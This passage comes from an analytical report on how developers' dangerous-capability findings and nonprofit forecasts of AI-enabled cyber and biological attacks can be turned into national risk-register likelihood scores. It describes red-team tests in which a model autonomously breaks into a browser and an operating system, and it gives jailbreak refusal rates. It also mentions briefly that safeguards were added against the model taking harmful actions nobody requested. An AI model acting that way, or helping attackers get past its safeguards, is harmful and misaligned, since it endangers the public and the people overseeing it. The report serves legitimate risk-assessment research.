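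OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or directions. Astra had the source code and could use up to 64 subordinate agents. It broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts later realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

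These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the threshold requires. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's framework allows "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and treating the threshold as met was the cautious choice. But the designation doesn't establish that Astra could disrupt a water company's control systems, which are very different from a browser or an operating system.

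An attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they can try again. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. If every scenario had that success rate, an attacker with three independent attempts would succeed at least once 93% of the time (1 − 0.41³). If the first failure alerted the defenders, the attacker would have only a 59% chance. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, which could let more groups attack or let the same groups attack more often.

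The tests measured what Astra could do with special access, not what an ordinary user would get. For the public version, OpenAI added safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards, including automated monitors and account restrictions, so the real chance of getting useful help should be lower, and a user who got a harmful answer would still have to carry out the attack.

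Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) blurred the difference between ability and danger by describing the model as a "critical" cybersecurity *risk*, when OpenAI had designated a level of *capability*. The designation also prompted OpenAI to add safeguards against Astra taking harmful actions that no user had asked for. Such actions aren't misuse, so an assessor can't treat OpenAI's whole response as a measure of the threat from attackers.

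### Biological findings at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons, but describes this as a precaution. Its tests cover practical laboratory skills, which it believes are one of the main obstacles for novices. Astra passed OpenAI's marker on three of the four tests:

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
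| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

On the test of practical knowledge, Astra's result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra answered the equivalent of 38 out of 60 questions correctly and refused or didn't fully answer another 16. OpenAI counted all 16 as correct so that safety training wouldn't hide Astra's knowledge. Astra would have reached the marker if it knew the answers to 10 of them, which seems likely given how well it did on the rest. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies of people using the models could still change its conclusion.

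Astra stayed below the markers on all four tests for Critical. OpenAI says these markers are difficult to set and describes them as preliminary. For three of the tests, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. This classification therefore depends partly on the June assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

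"CB-2 not reached" and Anthropic's remark about well-resourced attackers can both be true, because a model may help a skilled team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. An assessor who read only the label would miss the help to the people most capable of a catastrophic attack, so the remark is more useful for a national assessment.

Anthropic uses several kinds of tests to assess dangerous capabilities. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, asked experts to probe the model, and set it virology and computational biology tasks. Scores on tests like these become less informative as models approach the maximum score. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model did so well on many of the tests that conclusions about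 its risk involved "judgment calls".

### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, 25 days before designating its Astra model as Critical, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that level. It then tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was describing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach Critical. Anthropic had used similar wording a year earlier in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need the company's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it applied them.

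The phrase sets a standard of proof under which the developer takes precautions unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold. This is sensible when the possible harm is severe and the precautions are a small burden by comparison.

But the phrase doesn't tell readers how likely the model is to have the ability. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. It runs a test that 95% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of harmless ones, because the test has become too easy. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only to 28%:

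(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

If only 5% of harmless models passed, the chance would rise to 83%. The developer could truthfully write "cannot rule out" in both cases. As tests become too easy, developers may use the phrase more often even if models are no more dangerous.

Both percentages also concern the model rather than an attack. Suppose the two-year chance of an attack is 2% if the model has the ability and 1% if it doesn't. An assessor who was 28% sure the model had the ability would put the chance of the attack at about 1.3%, and one who was 83% sure would put it at about 1.8%. Either way, the attack would score 3 for likelihood on the UK register.

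### Risk levels without percentages

In its framework, OpenAI says it measures a model's capabilities and also evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" once people can use the model, taking safeguards into account. Staff must write an internal report that includes the remaining risk of severe harm. Company leaders may then release the model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The framework's main text doesn't define "sufficiently" as a percentage.

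When OpenAI announced the Astra designation, it concluded that the safeguards met this standard but gave no probability of an attack or expected loss. The public summary omits parts of OpenAI's internal report, partly because some details might help attackers, but OpenAI could publish a range for the remaining risk without revealing those details.

Anthropic now focuses less on single thresholds and more on overall risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for Risk Reports that cover all of its models together, and for outside experts to review them. Those reports are the natural place to give a probability of misuse. In its assessments of individual models, Anthropic has described risk in words. For example, it noted that it was uncertain how much Claude Sonnet 5 would help attackers who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and called that help "limited",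 which could still mean doubling a small probability.

### Using a finding in a government likelihood score

Of the three things that UK officials judge before they score an attack's likelihood, developers' findings are mainly evidence about capability:

| Part of the score | What a finding can tell assessors | What they still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do, how reliably, and at what cost | Which groups can get the model without its safeguards, and what else they lack |
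| Intent | Nothing | Who wants to attack, and whether easier methods would encourage them |
| Vulnerability | That some widely used software has unknown flaws | How well a particular target is protected, and how quickly it installs fixes |

To judge capability, assessors need to know which version of a model attackers can use. On the day OpenAI announced the Astra designation, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An attacker who gained access to Mythos would therefore get more help with those tasks from the same underlying model.

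Tests on real software provide a little evidence about vulnerability. Astra's success showed that a widely used browser and operating system had serious unknown flaws, but OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers so they could fix them.

How much a finding changes the final score depends heavily on intent. Suppose a finding convinces assessors that AI raises a group's chance of being capable of an attack from 10% to 30%, and the target's defences have a 40% chance of failing. If the group has a 60% chance of trying in the next two years, the likelihood of a successful attack would rise from 2.4% to 7.2%, and the score from 3 to 4. If it has a 1% chance of trying, the likelihood would rise from 0.04% to 0.12%, and the score would stay at 1.

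Developers' threat scenarios could be as useful to officials as their test scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses involved, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. A risk owner has to define much the same things for a reasonable worst-case scenario. One of OpenAI's scenarios for Astra, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, overlaps with the attack on a water company in the UK register. Another is an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could be far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

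A finding can also be relevant to impact. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk to include both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage they could do. Officials would need separate findings on barriers and damage.

Developers have information that might show intent, which test results can't show. OpenAI monitors for misuse and restricts accounts it considers high risk. Counts of users who persistently sought help with an attack would give assessors some evidence of how many people are trying, although many of these users would be curious, testing the safeguards or doing legitimate research. The counts would also exclude anyone running a model on their own computer.

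## Nonprofit and academic estimates of misuse risk

Developers test what an AI system can do, but national risk assessors need to know how likely an attack is. A few nonprofits and academic groups have tried to connect capabilities to likelihood. They ask experts for probabilities, model an attack step by step, or run experiments with the kind of people AI might help. They publish their figures and many of the assumptions behind them, which governments mostly keep secret.

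### The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. More than three quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability.

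| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar.

In the influenza scenario, safeguards cut the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%. The 1.5% estimate comes from a different scenario, so the reduction was not from 1.5% to 0.4%. FRI's package of safeguards was demanding, because developers had to keep their best models closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and prevent users from getting around the models' restrictions. An attacker with a capable open model would avoid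 both measures, leaving only the package's DNA screening.

Most experts expected AI to reach the scenarios' abilities between 2030 and 2040. But FRI tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that o3 already matched the virologists in April 2025. This result met the condition for the 1.5% forecast.

The risk now may be lower than 1.5%. A forecaster who gave both median answers must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of reaching that level in time, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Someone who thinks an ability is that unlikely may, when asked to suppose it exists, imagine that AI has also advanced faster in every other way. A model that passes the test without those other advances would be less dangerous than the one they had in mind.

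The figures also cover more than misuse. FRI counts accidental releases as "human-caused" in a later survey, and the term probably means the same here. If so, the 0.3% covers both attacks and laboratory accidents, with or without AI. The rise to 1.5% is closer to the risk that AI adds, but the baseline already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected by 2028.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

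Forecasts like these depend heavily on whether AI can teach inexperienced people to do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of this in February 2026. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. Everyone had the necessary materials but few instructions.

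In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, FRI's account of the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it, so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap.

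With so few successes, a standard 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The trial is therefore compatible with AI doubling novices' chance of success or reducing it, but is hard to reconcile with a very large effect. The median forecaster in FRI's survey had expected a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%, which is well outside the interval.

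The trial is weak evidence about newer models, which have had more than a year to improve. Participants also didn't have to obtain their own materials or hide what they were doing, as real attackers would. A determined group might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, found that AI could enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level. Both results can be right, because someone can learn from a chatbot what to do and still lack the manual skill to do it. Evidence on planning attacks is older and weaker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of such studies, describes a RAND experiment in which 45 participants planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with AI and the internet did not score significantly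 higher than teams with the internet alone.

### What forecasters made of the trial

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

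Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together, though some of that agreement may have come from forecasters following the group.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would have to find to change people's minds. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The risk would only about double despite the fivefold difference in success rates. That is reasonable, because most people who gain the skill have no wish to attack anyone, and AI's help to novices has no effect on attacks by states or accidents in professional laboratories.

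The second survey is a reason to be wary of treating the earlier study's 1.5% as a forecast of the present risk. AI had already matched the virologists by the time FRI ran it, yet the median forecast was 0.3% even before anyone saw the trial results. The second survey's question also counted economic damage as well as deaths, which should have made the forecast slightly higher. The two surveys had different mixes of participants, which may explain part of the gap. But people may also find an ability more alarming when they imagine it than when it already exists and no epidemic has followed.

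### GovAI's model of attacks by individuals

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, who works at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined how much a given test result should change the estimated risk of an attack. He modelled only cases in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

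His model has six inputs, arranged much like the steps of an event tree:

- how many people have a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- how many the authorities would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he put at about 20%
- how many people the epidemic would kill, with a central figure of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million

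He made separate estimates for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. He then supposed that AI had crossed two thresholds by becoming able to raise the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and to help an attacker produce a satisfactory plan. A randomized trial would measure the first ability, and a panel of experts would judge the second.

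Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and supplied their own figures. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

| Estimate | Without these AI abilities | With them, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
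| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In Righetti's model, AI increases the number of people who could engineer a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the likelihood of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people are graduates rather than specialists, and he assumed that graduates are less likely to try. He put the yearly rate of attempts at 0.3 per million for people with biology doctorates and 0.03 per million for science graduates. He also assumed that AI would double the rate for graduates, because an easier attack would tempt more of them.

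The 1.0% estimate is conditional, and evidence from mid-2025 suggests that AI had not met its first condition. The upper end of the interval for the Active Site trial is a gain of about 7 percentage points, below the 10 that Righetti specified. The comparison is loose because the trial used different tasks and didn't measure the ability to make influenza. A trial with current models could also give a different result.

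Righetti also considered a third AI ability, helping attackers identify pathogens that could cause an epidemic. Adding it raised his estimate of expected deaths to 50,000 a year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000. He regards his figures as a lower bound for the total biological risk from AI systems with these abilities, because he left out states, larger groups and attacks with agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

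A sevenfold increase can be consistent with the doubling that FRI's forecasters expected from a large laboratory effect. Suppose the total chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, of which lone attackers account for 0.05 percentage points. If AI multiplied their contribution by seven, to 0.35 points, and changed nothing else, the total would double to 0.6%. How dangerous a test result seems therefore depends on how much of the existing risk comes from the people AI would help.

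### SaferAI's models of cyber attack

Cyber attacks are common, so modellers can begin with data on past attacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), using the general approach from its *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model covers, in order, the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the loss from a successful attack.

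The researchers chose a set of attack scenarios and estimated the risk in each without AI. They divided the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking tactics and techniques. They then repeated the estimates for attackers who have AI.

An invented example shows how the chain works:

| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker each year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
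|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| With AI | 120 | 15 | 3% | $500,000 | $27 million |

None of the individual changes is dramatic, but together they multiply the expected loss by 2.7.

SaferAI used two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, to decide how far each number should move. Experts look at what a model with a given score can do and judge how much it would help at a given step, since no formula converts a score into a probability of a successful attack. For instance, they might estimate that a model able to solve a certain difficult task would raise attackers' chance of success from 2% to 3%, with a plausible range of 2% to 5%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) covers this conversion, the most subjective part of the method.

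SaferAI surveyed human experts in repeated rounds and also used language models to simulate experts, which makes it practical to estimate many more values. The models are cheap to run and consistent, but they may all miss the same things where a varied group of people would not, so their estimates need checking against human ones.

The researchers then combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. As in DHS's 2006 bioterrorism model, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges. The results form a distribution of the expected harm. In the invented example, varying only the success rate, from 2% to 5%, would give a loss with AI of $18 million to $45 million, or 1.8 to 4.5 times the baseline. Uncertainty about the number of attackers and attempts would widen that range.

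SaferAI expresses AI's effect as a proportionate increase in expected harm, which is useful when the number of attackers is uncertain. If the true number of attackers in the example were half as large both with and without AI, each loss would halve but the ratio would still be 2.7. Like DHS's 2006 ranking, though, the ratio doesn't show how large the risk is.

The results also go out of date quickly. SaferAI based its "state of the art" case on the benchmark performance of models available in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's Astra broke into far more test targets than the company's previous model did, so the uplift would probably be larger today.

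### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the highest published percentages. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

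The study divides AI risks into 24 domains. For each domain in which they had expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, participants gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 domains.

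The definition of catastrophe is very broad, covering outcomes that kill more than a million people, cause at least $100 billion in financial loss, or do damage that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy or a "total surveillance state". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these levels are not equivalent. An expert who gave cyber attacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of financial loss and expected no deaths.

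The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it looks. The researchers raised it from $10 billion after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If AI added $20 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, the increase would total $100 billion over five years. An expert could reasonably have counted this as a catastrophe even if no single attack was exceptional.

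Only three of the 24 domains are specifically about misuse:

- Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm. The average probability of catastrophe was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. It fell to 12% on the assumption that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks.
- Disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale, including propaganda and censorship by governments.
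- Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including blackmail.

A fourth domain, "dangerous capabilities", covers misuse, but also accidents and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Its average was 21.5%, falling to 12% with practical safeguards. Most of the other domains concern different problems, such as unemployment, discrimination and data centres' energy use, so "18 of 24" is not a finding about attacks.

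Even the 21% for cyber attacks and weapons is hard to apply to any one threat. The domain includes hacking, CBRN weapons, explosives and autonomous weapons, and covers national arms programmes as well as lone criminals. A war in which AI-guided weapons killed a million people would count, and so would an expensive wave of ransomware. Readers can't tell from the average how much of the 21% is due to biological attacks.

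The interval of 15.1% to 27.5% describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experts' estimates varied far more widely. The type of average also matters. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%. FRI reports medians, so a few very worried experts would have much less influence on its figures than on the Delphi results. Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as a summary of what experts believe rather than of how often such events happen.

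### Rare events

A forecast of 0.3% a year is as hard to check against events as an intelligence agency's forecast of a rare attack. Righetti accepts this, citing JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, on how little past experience helps to validate such predictions. But he argues that developers and governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that a model with explicit numbers at least makes it clear which assumptions experts disagree about. He also recommends combining the numbers with written analysis.

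FRI partly tested its forecasters by also asking them to predict results that would soon be known. The 15 who were most accurate about the laboratory trial and related questions gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards. Both figures are lower than the whole group's, but the differences are small compared with the spread of opinion. Accuracy on these questions is useful evidence of who understands laboratory work, but predicting an epidemic also requires judgements about terrorists, accidents and the spread of disease, which the trial did not test.

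### Who the experts are

People who study AI risks professionally may be more worried about them than others with similar knowledge. The Delphi participants were especially prone to this bias, because some had volunteered and each rated only the domains they specialised in. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America.

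Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this and reply that general forecasters wouldn't know enough to distinguish between 24 technical domains. That is a fair defence of the study's ranking of risks but a less convincing one of its probabilities, because someone can know a field well and still exaggerate the chance of disaster in it.

Earlier forecasts support that concern. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces figures from an FRI tournament on the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030. The median expert's estimate was 1.22%, nearly five times the median superforecaster's 0.25%. In the survey about the laboratory trial, superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate, with the median virologist expecting 40% of the AI group to succeed. But the survey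 included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

This objection applies less to FRI's 2025 study, because FRI questioned superforecasters separately and their answers were similar. That agreement doesn't prove the answers correct, since both groups relied on the same limited evidence.

### Assumed numbers of attackers

Righetti had to assume how many people would try to start an epidemic. If all his assumed rates of attempts were ten times too high, his estimate of the likelihood of an epidemic would be about ten times too high as well. He estimated that about 20% of the 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, or 30,000 people, could make a virus. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, that group would produce roughly one attempt every 110 years, too few to test his assumption against history.

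He estimated the rates from case studies of bioterrorism, a forecasting survey, interviews with experts and, where direct evidence was lacking, comparisons with other kinds of violence or crime. He asked his reviewers to replace his assumptions with their own, and published an online calculator so that anyone could do the same. The reviewers' central results were close to his, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had read his analysis, which may have drawn their estimates towards his.

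The calculator is probably the most useful of these responses for a government. Intelligence agencies know more than outside researchers about who is trying to obtain biological weapons, so officials could replace the model's figure for attempts with their own classified one. They could see whether AI would still make a significant difference if attackers were much rarer than Righetti assumed.

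## Comparing the figures on one scale

An official who put a classified figure for attempted attacks into Righetti's calculator would get the yearly chance of an epidemic somewhere in the world. The UK register uses the chance that an attack harms the UK within two years. Simple arithmetic can convert the yearly chance into a two-year one, but the result would still be the chance of an epidemic anywhere, not of an attack that harms the UK.

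### Six questions about a figure

- Which event? An epidemic can start with an attack or an accident, and most CBRN attacks wouldn't cause one.
- How severe? Large attacks are rarer than small ones. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack five times rarer, raising the minimum from 1,000 deaths to 100,000 would divide the probability by 25.
- Where? UK officials concentrate on harm inside the country. The main outside forecasts cover the whole world.
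- Over what period? A longer period gives a higher probability even when the danger is the same.
- From all causes, or only through AI? A total includes attacks that would have happened without AI.
- On what condition? Righetti cites an assessment by Rose and colleagues that gives highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen. That applies only to people who try, and hardly anyone does.

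| Source and figure | Event and severity | Place | Period | Causes | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2025: 1–5% | Larger-scale CBRN attack, catastrophic impact | UK | 2 years | All, including AI | None |
| UK register, 2025: 5–25% | Cyber attack on infrastructure, moderate impact | UK | 2 years | All, including AI | None |
| DHS report, 2024: no figure | Chemical or biological attack, no minimum harm | US | None | AI's contribution | None |
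| RAND: risk rising | Catastrophe that significantly harms civilisation | World | Next decade | Six hazards, including AI | None |
| OpenAI on Astra: Critical for cyber | Ability to attack well-defended systems | Not specified | None | One model | Testers had special access |
| OpenAI on Astra: High for biology and chemistry | Ability to help novices create known threats | Not specified | None | One model | Compared with 2021 tools |
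| Forecasting Research Institute: 0.3% | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | World | 2028 | All, probably including accidents | None |
| The same study: 1.5% | The same | World | 2028 | The same | AI matches a top team of virologists |
| Righetti: 0.15% | Epidemic started by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | World | 1 year | Deliberate attacks | Without the specified AI abilities |
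| Righetti: 1.0% | The same | World | 1 year | The same | AI has two specified abilities, no new safeguards |
| Saeri and colleagues: 21.0% | Cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm, with over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage | World | 5 years | Only through AI | No new safeguards |

The US reports and the developers' findings contain no figures to convert. RAND planned to estimate likelihoods only "where feasible", and a capability finding doesn't cover a set period. Only the register and the nonprofit and academic estimates are left to compare.

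### Converting between periods

If an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* years is:

p(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance of getting through one year without the event. Raising it to the power *T* gives the chance of getting through the whole period without the event, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one event. For small probabilities over short periods, multiplying *p* by *T* is close enough.

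To go the other way, take the *T*th root. The register's 5% to 25% over two years becomes 1 − √0.95 = 2.5% to 1 − √0.75 = 13.4% a year. The same calculation for every band also shows how much the register's two periods matter:

| Score | Chance in the register's period | Yearly chance for attacks (two-year period) | Yearly chance for other risks (five-year period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.04% |
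| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 13.4% | above 5.6% |

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* applies the same method to a much longer period, converting a 30.1% probability between 2023 and 2100 to about 0.46% a year.

The formula works only if the yearly chance stays constant and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither is safe to assume for AI-enabled misuse, because a successful attack could inspire imitators or prompt governments to tighten security, and the models available to attackers keep improving. If the yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.5% to 1%, 2%, 3% and then 4%, the five-year chance is about 10%. A constant rate with the same total would give a chance of about 4% over any two years, but here the chance is 1.5% over the first two years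 and 6.9% over the last two, and those figures get different scores on the register.

### Placing outside forecasts on the register

The median expert in the 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave a yearly chance of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Over two years, these become:

- 1 − 0.997² = 0.6%, which would score 2
- 1 − 0.985² = 3.0%, which would score 3

So a fivefold rise in risk moves the score by one step. The scale's fivefold bands almost guarantee this.

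Neither score belongs in the UK register, though, because FRI's forecast covers the whole world. If an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, spread evenly across the world's population, about 850 would be in the UK, which has just under 1% of that population. By deaths alone, its impact would score 4 rather than 5. An epidemic confined to another continent might kill nobody in the UK.

The forecast also seems to include laboratory accidents, which the register lists separately and assesses over five years. Over that period, the two forecasts become 1.5% and 7.3%, and each scores one step higher. FRI's minimum death toll is also a hundred times the threshold for the register's top band, so a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people in London would be catastrophic on the register but wouldn't count towards FRI's forecast.

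Some of these differences make FRI's figure too high for the register and others make it too low. An invented calculation shows what a proper conversion would need. Start with 0.3% a year, and suppose that half of these epidemics begin with an attack (0.15%) and that 60% of those kill more than 1,000 people in the UK (0.09%). Then add attacks that kill more than 1,000 people in the UK but too few worldwide for FRI's forecast:

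- If their yearly chance is 0.05%, the total is 0.14% a year, or 0.28% over two years, which scores 2.
- If it is 0.5%, the total is 0.59% a year, or 1.2% over two years, which scores 3.

The score depends mainly on the smaller attacks, and FRI's question excluded them.

Righetti placed his own estimates on an adapted version of the register's grid, in what he called a stylised plot. Over two years, his annual estimate of 0.15% becomes 0.3% (score 2), and his conditional estimate of 1.0% becomes about 2% (score 3). The event he estimated is closer to a register entry than FRI's because it covers only deliberate attacks, but it is still worldwide. The 90% interval for his conditional estimate runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, or from 0.3% to 24% over two years, which could score 2, 3 or 4.

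He also linked his result to OpenAI's definition of severe harm by valuing the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $8.75 million each, or roughly $100 billion in total. But OpenAI defines severe harm by the damage done, while an expected loss also depends on how likely the damage is. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm even if it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, which makes its expected toll only 2.5 deaths a year.

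The Delphi study's figures require even more caution. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% over five years as a reference level for comparing their 24 domains, and they warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could push a domain across that level. Over two years, 10% becomes 1 − 0.9^(2/5) = 4.1%, which would score 3. Their 21.0% for cyber attacks and weapons becomes 9.0%, which would score 4.

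Those conversions are unreliable even as arithmetic. The formula is for events that happen at a particular moment, but an expert may have been thinking of losses that build up. Extra cybercrime losses of $20 billion a year, for instance, would reach only $40 billion after two years, well short of the study's minimum. The study also reports means, and converting a mean gives a different result from averaging the converted answers. If nine experts say 5% over five years and one says 95%, their mean of 14% converts to 5.9% over two years, but converting each answer before averaging gives 8.8%. Medians avoid this problem because conversion keeps the answers in the same order.

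### Definitions, disagreement and access

Different definitions could explain most of the gap between the highest and lowest of these figures. The Delphi study's 21.0% is equivalent to about 4.6% a year, fifteen times FRI's baseline of 0.3%. A person could believe both figures if they thought nearly all of the 4.6% came from expensive cyber attacks and wars.

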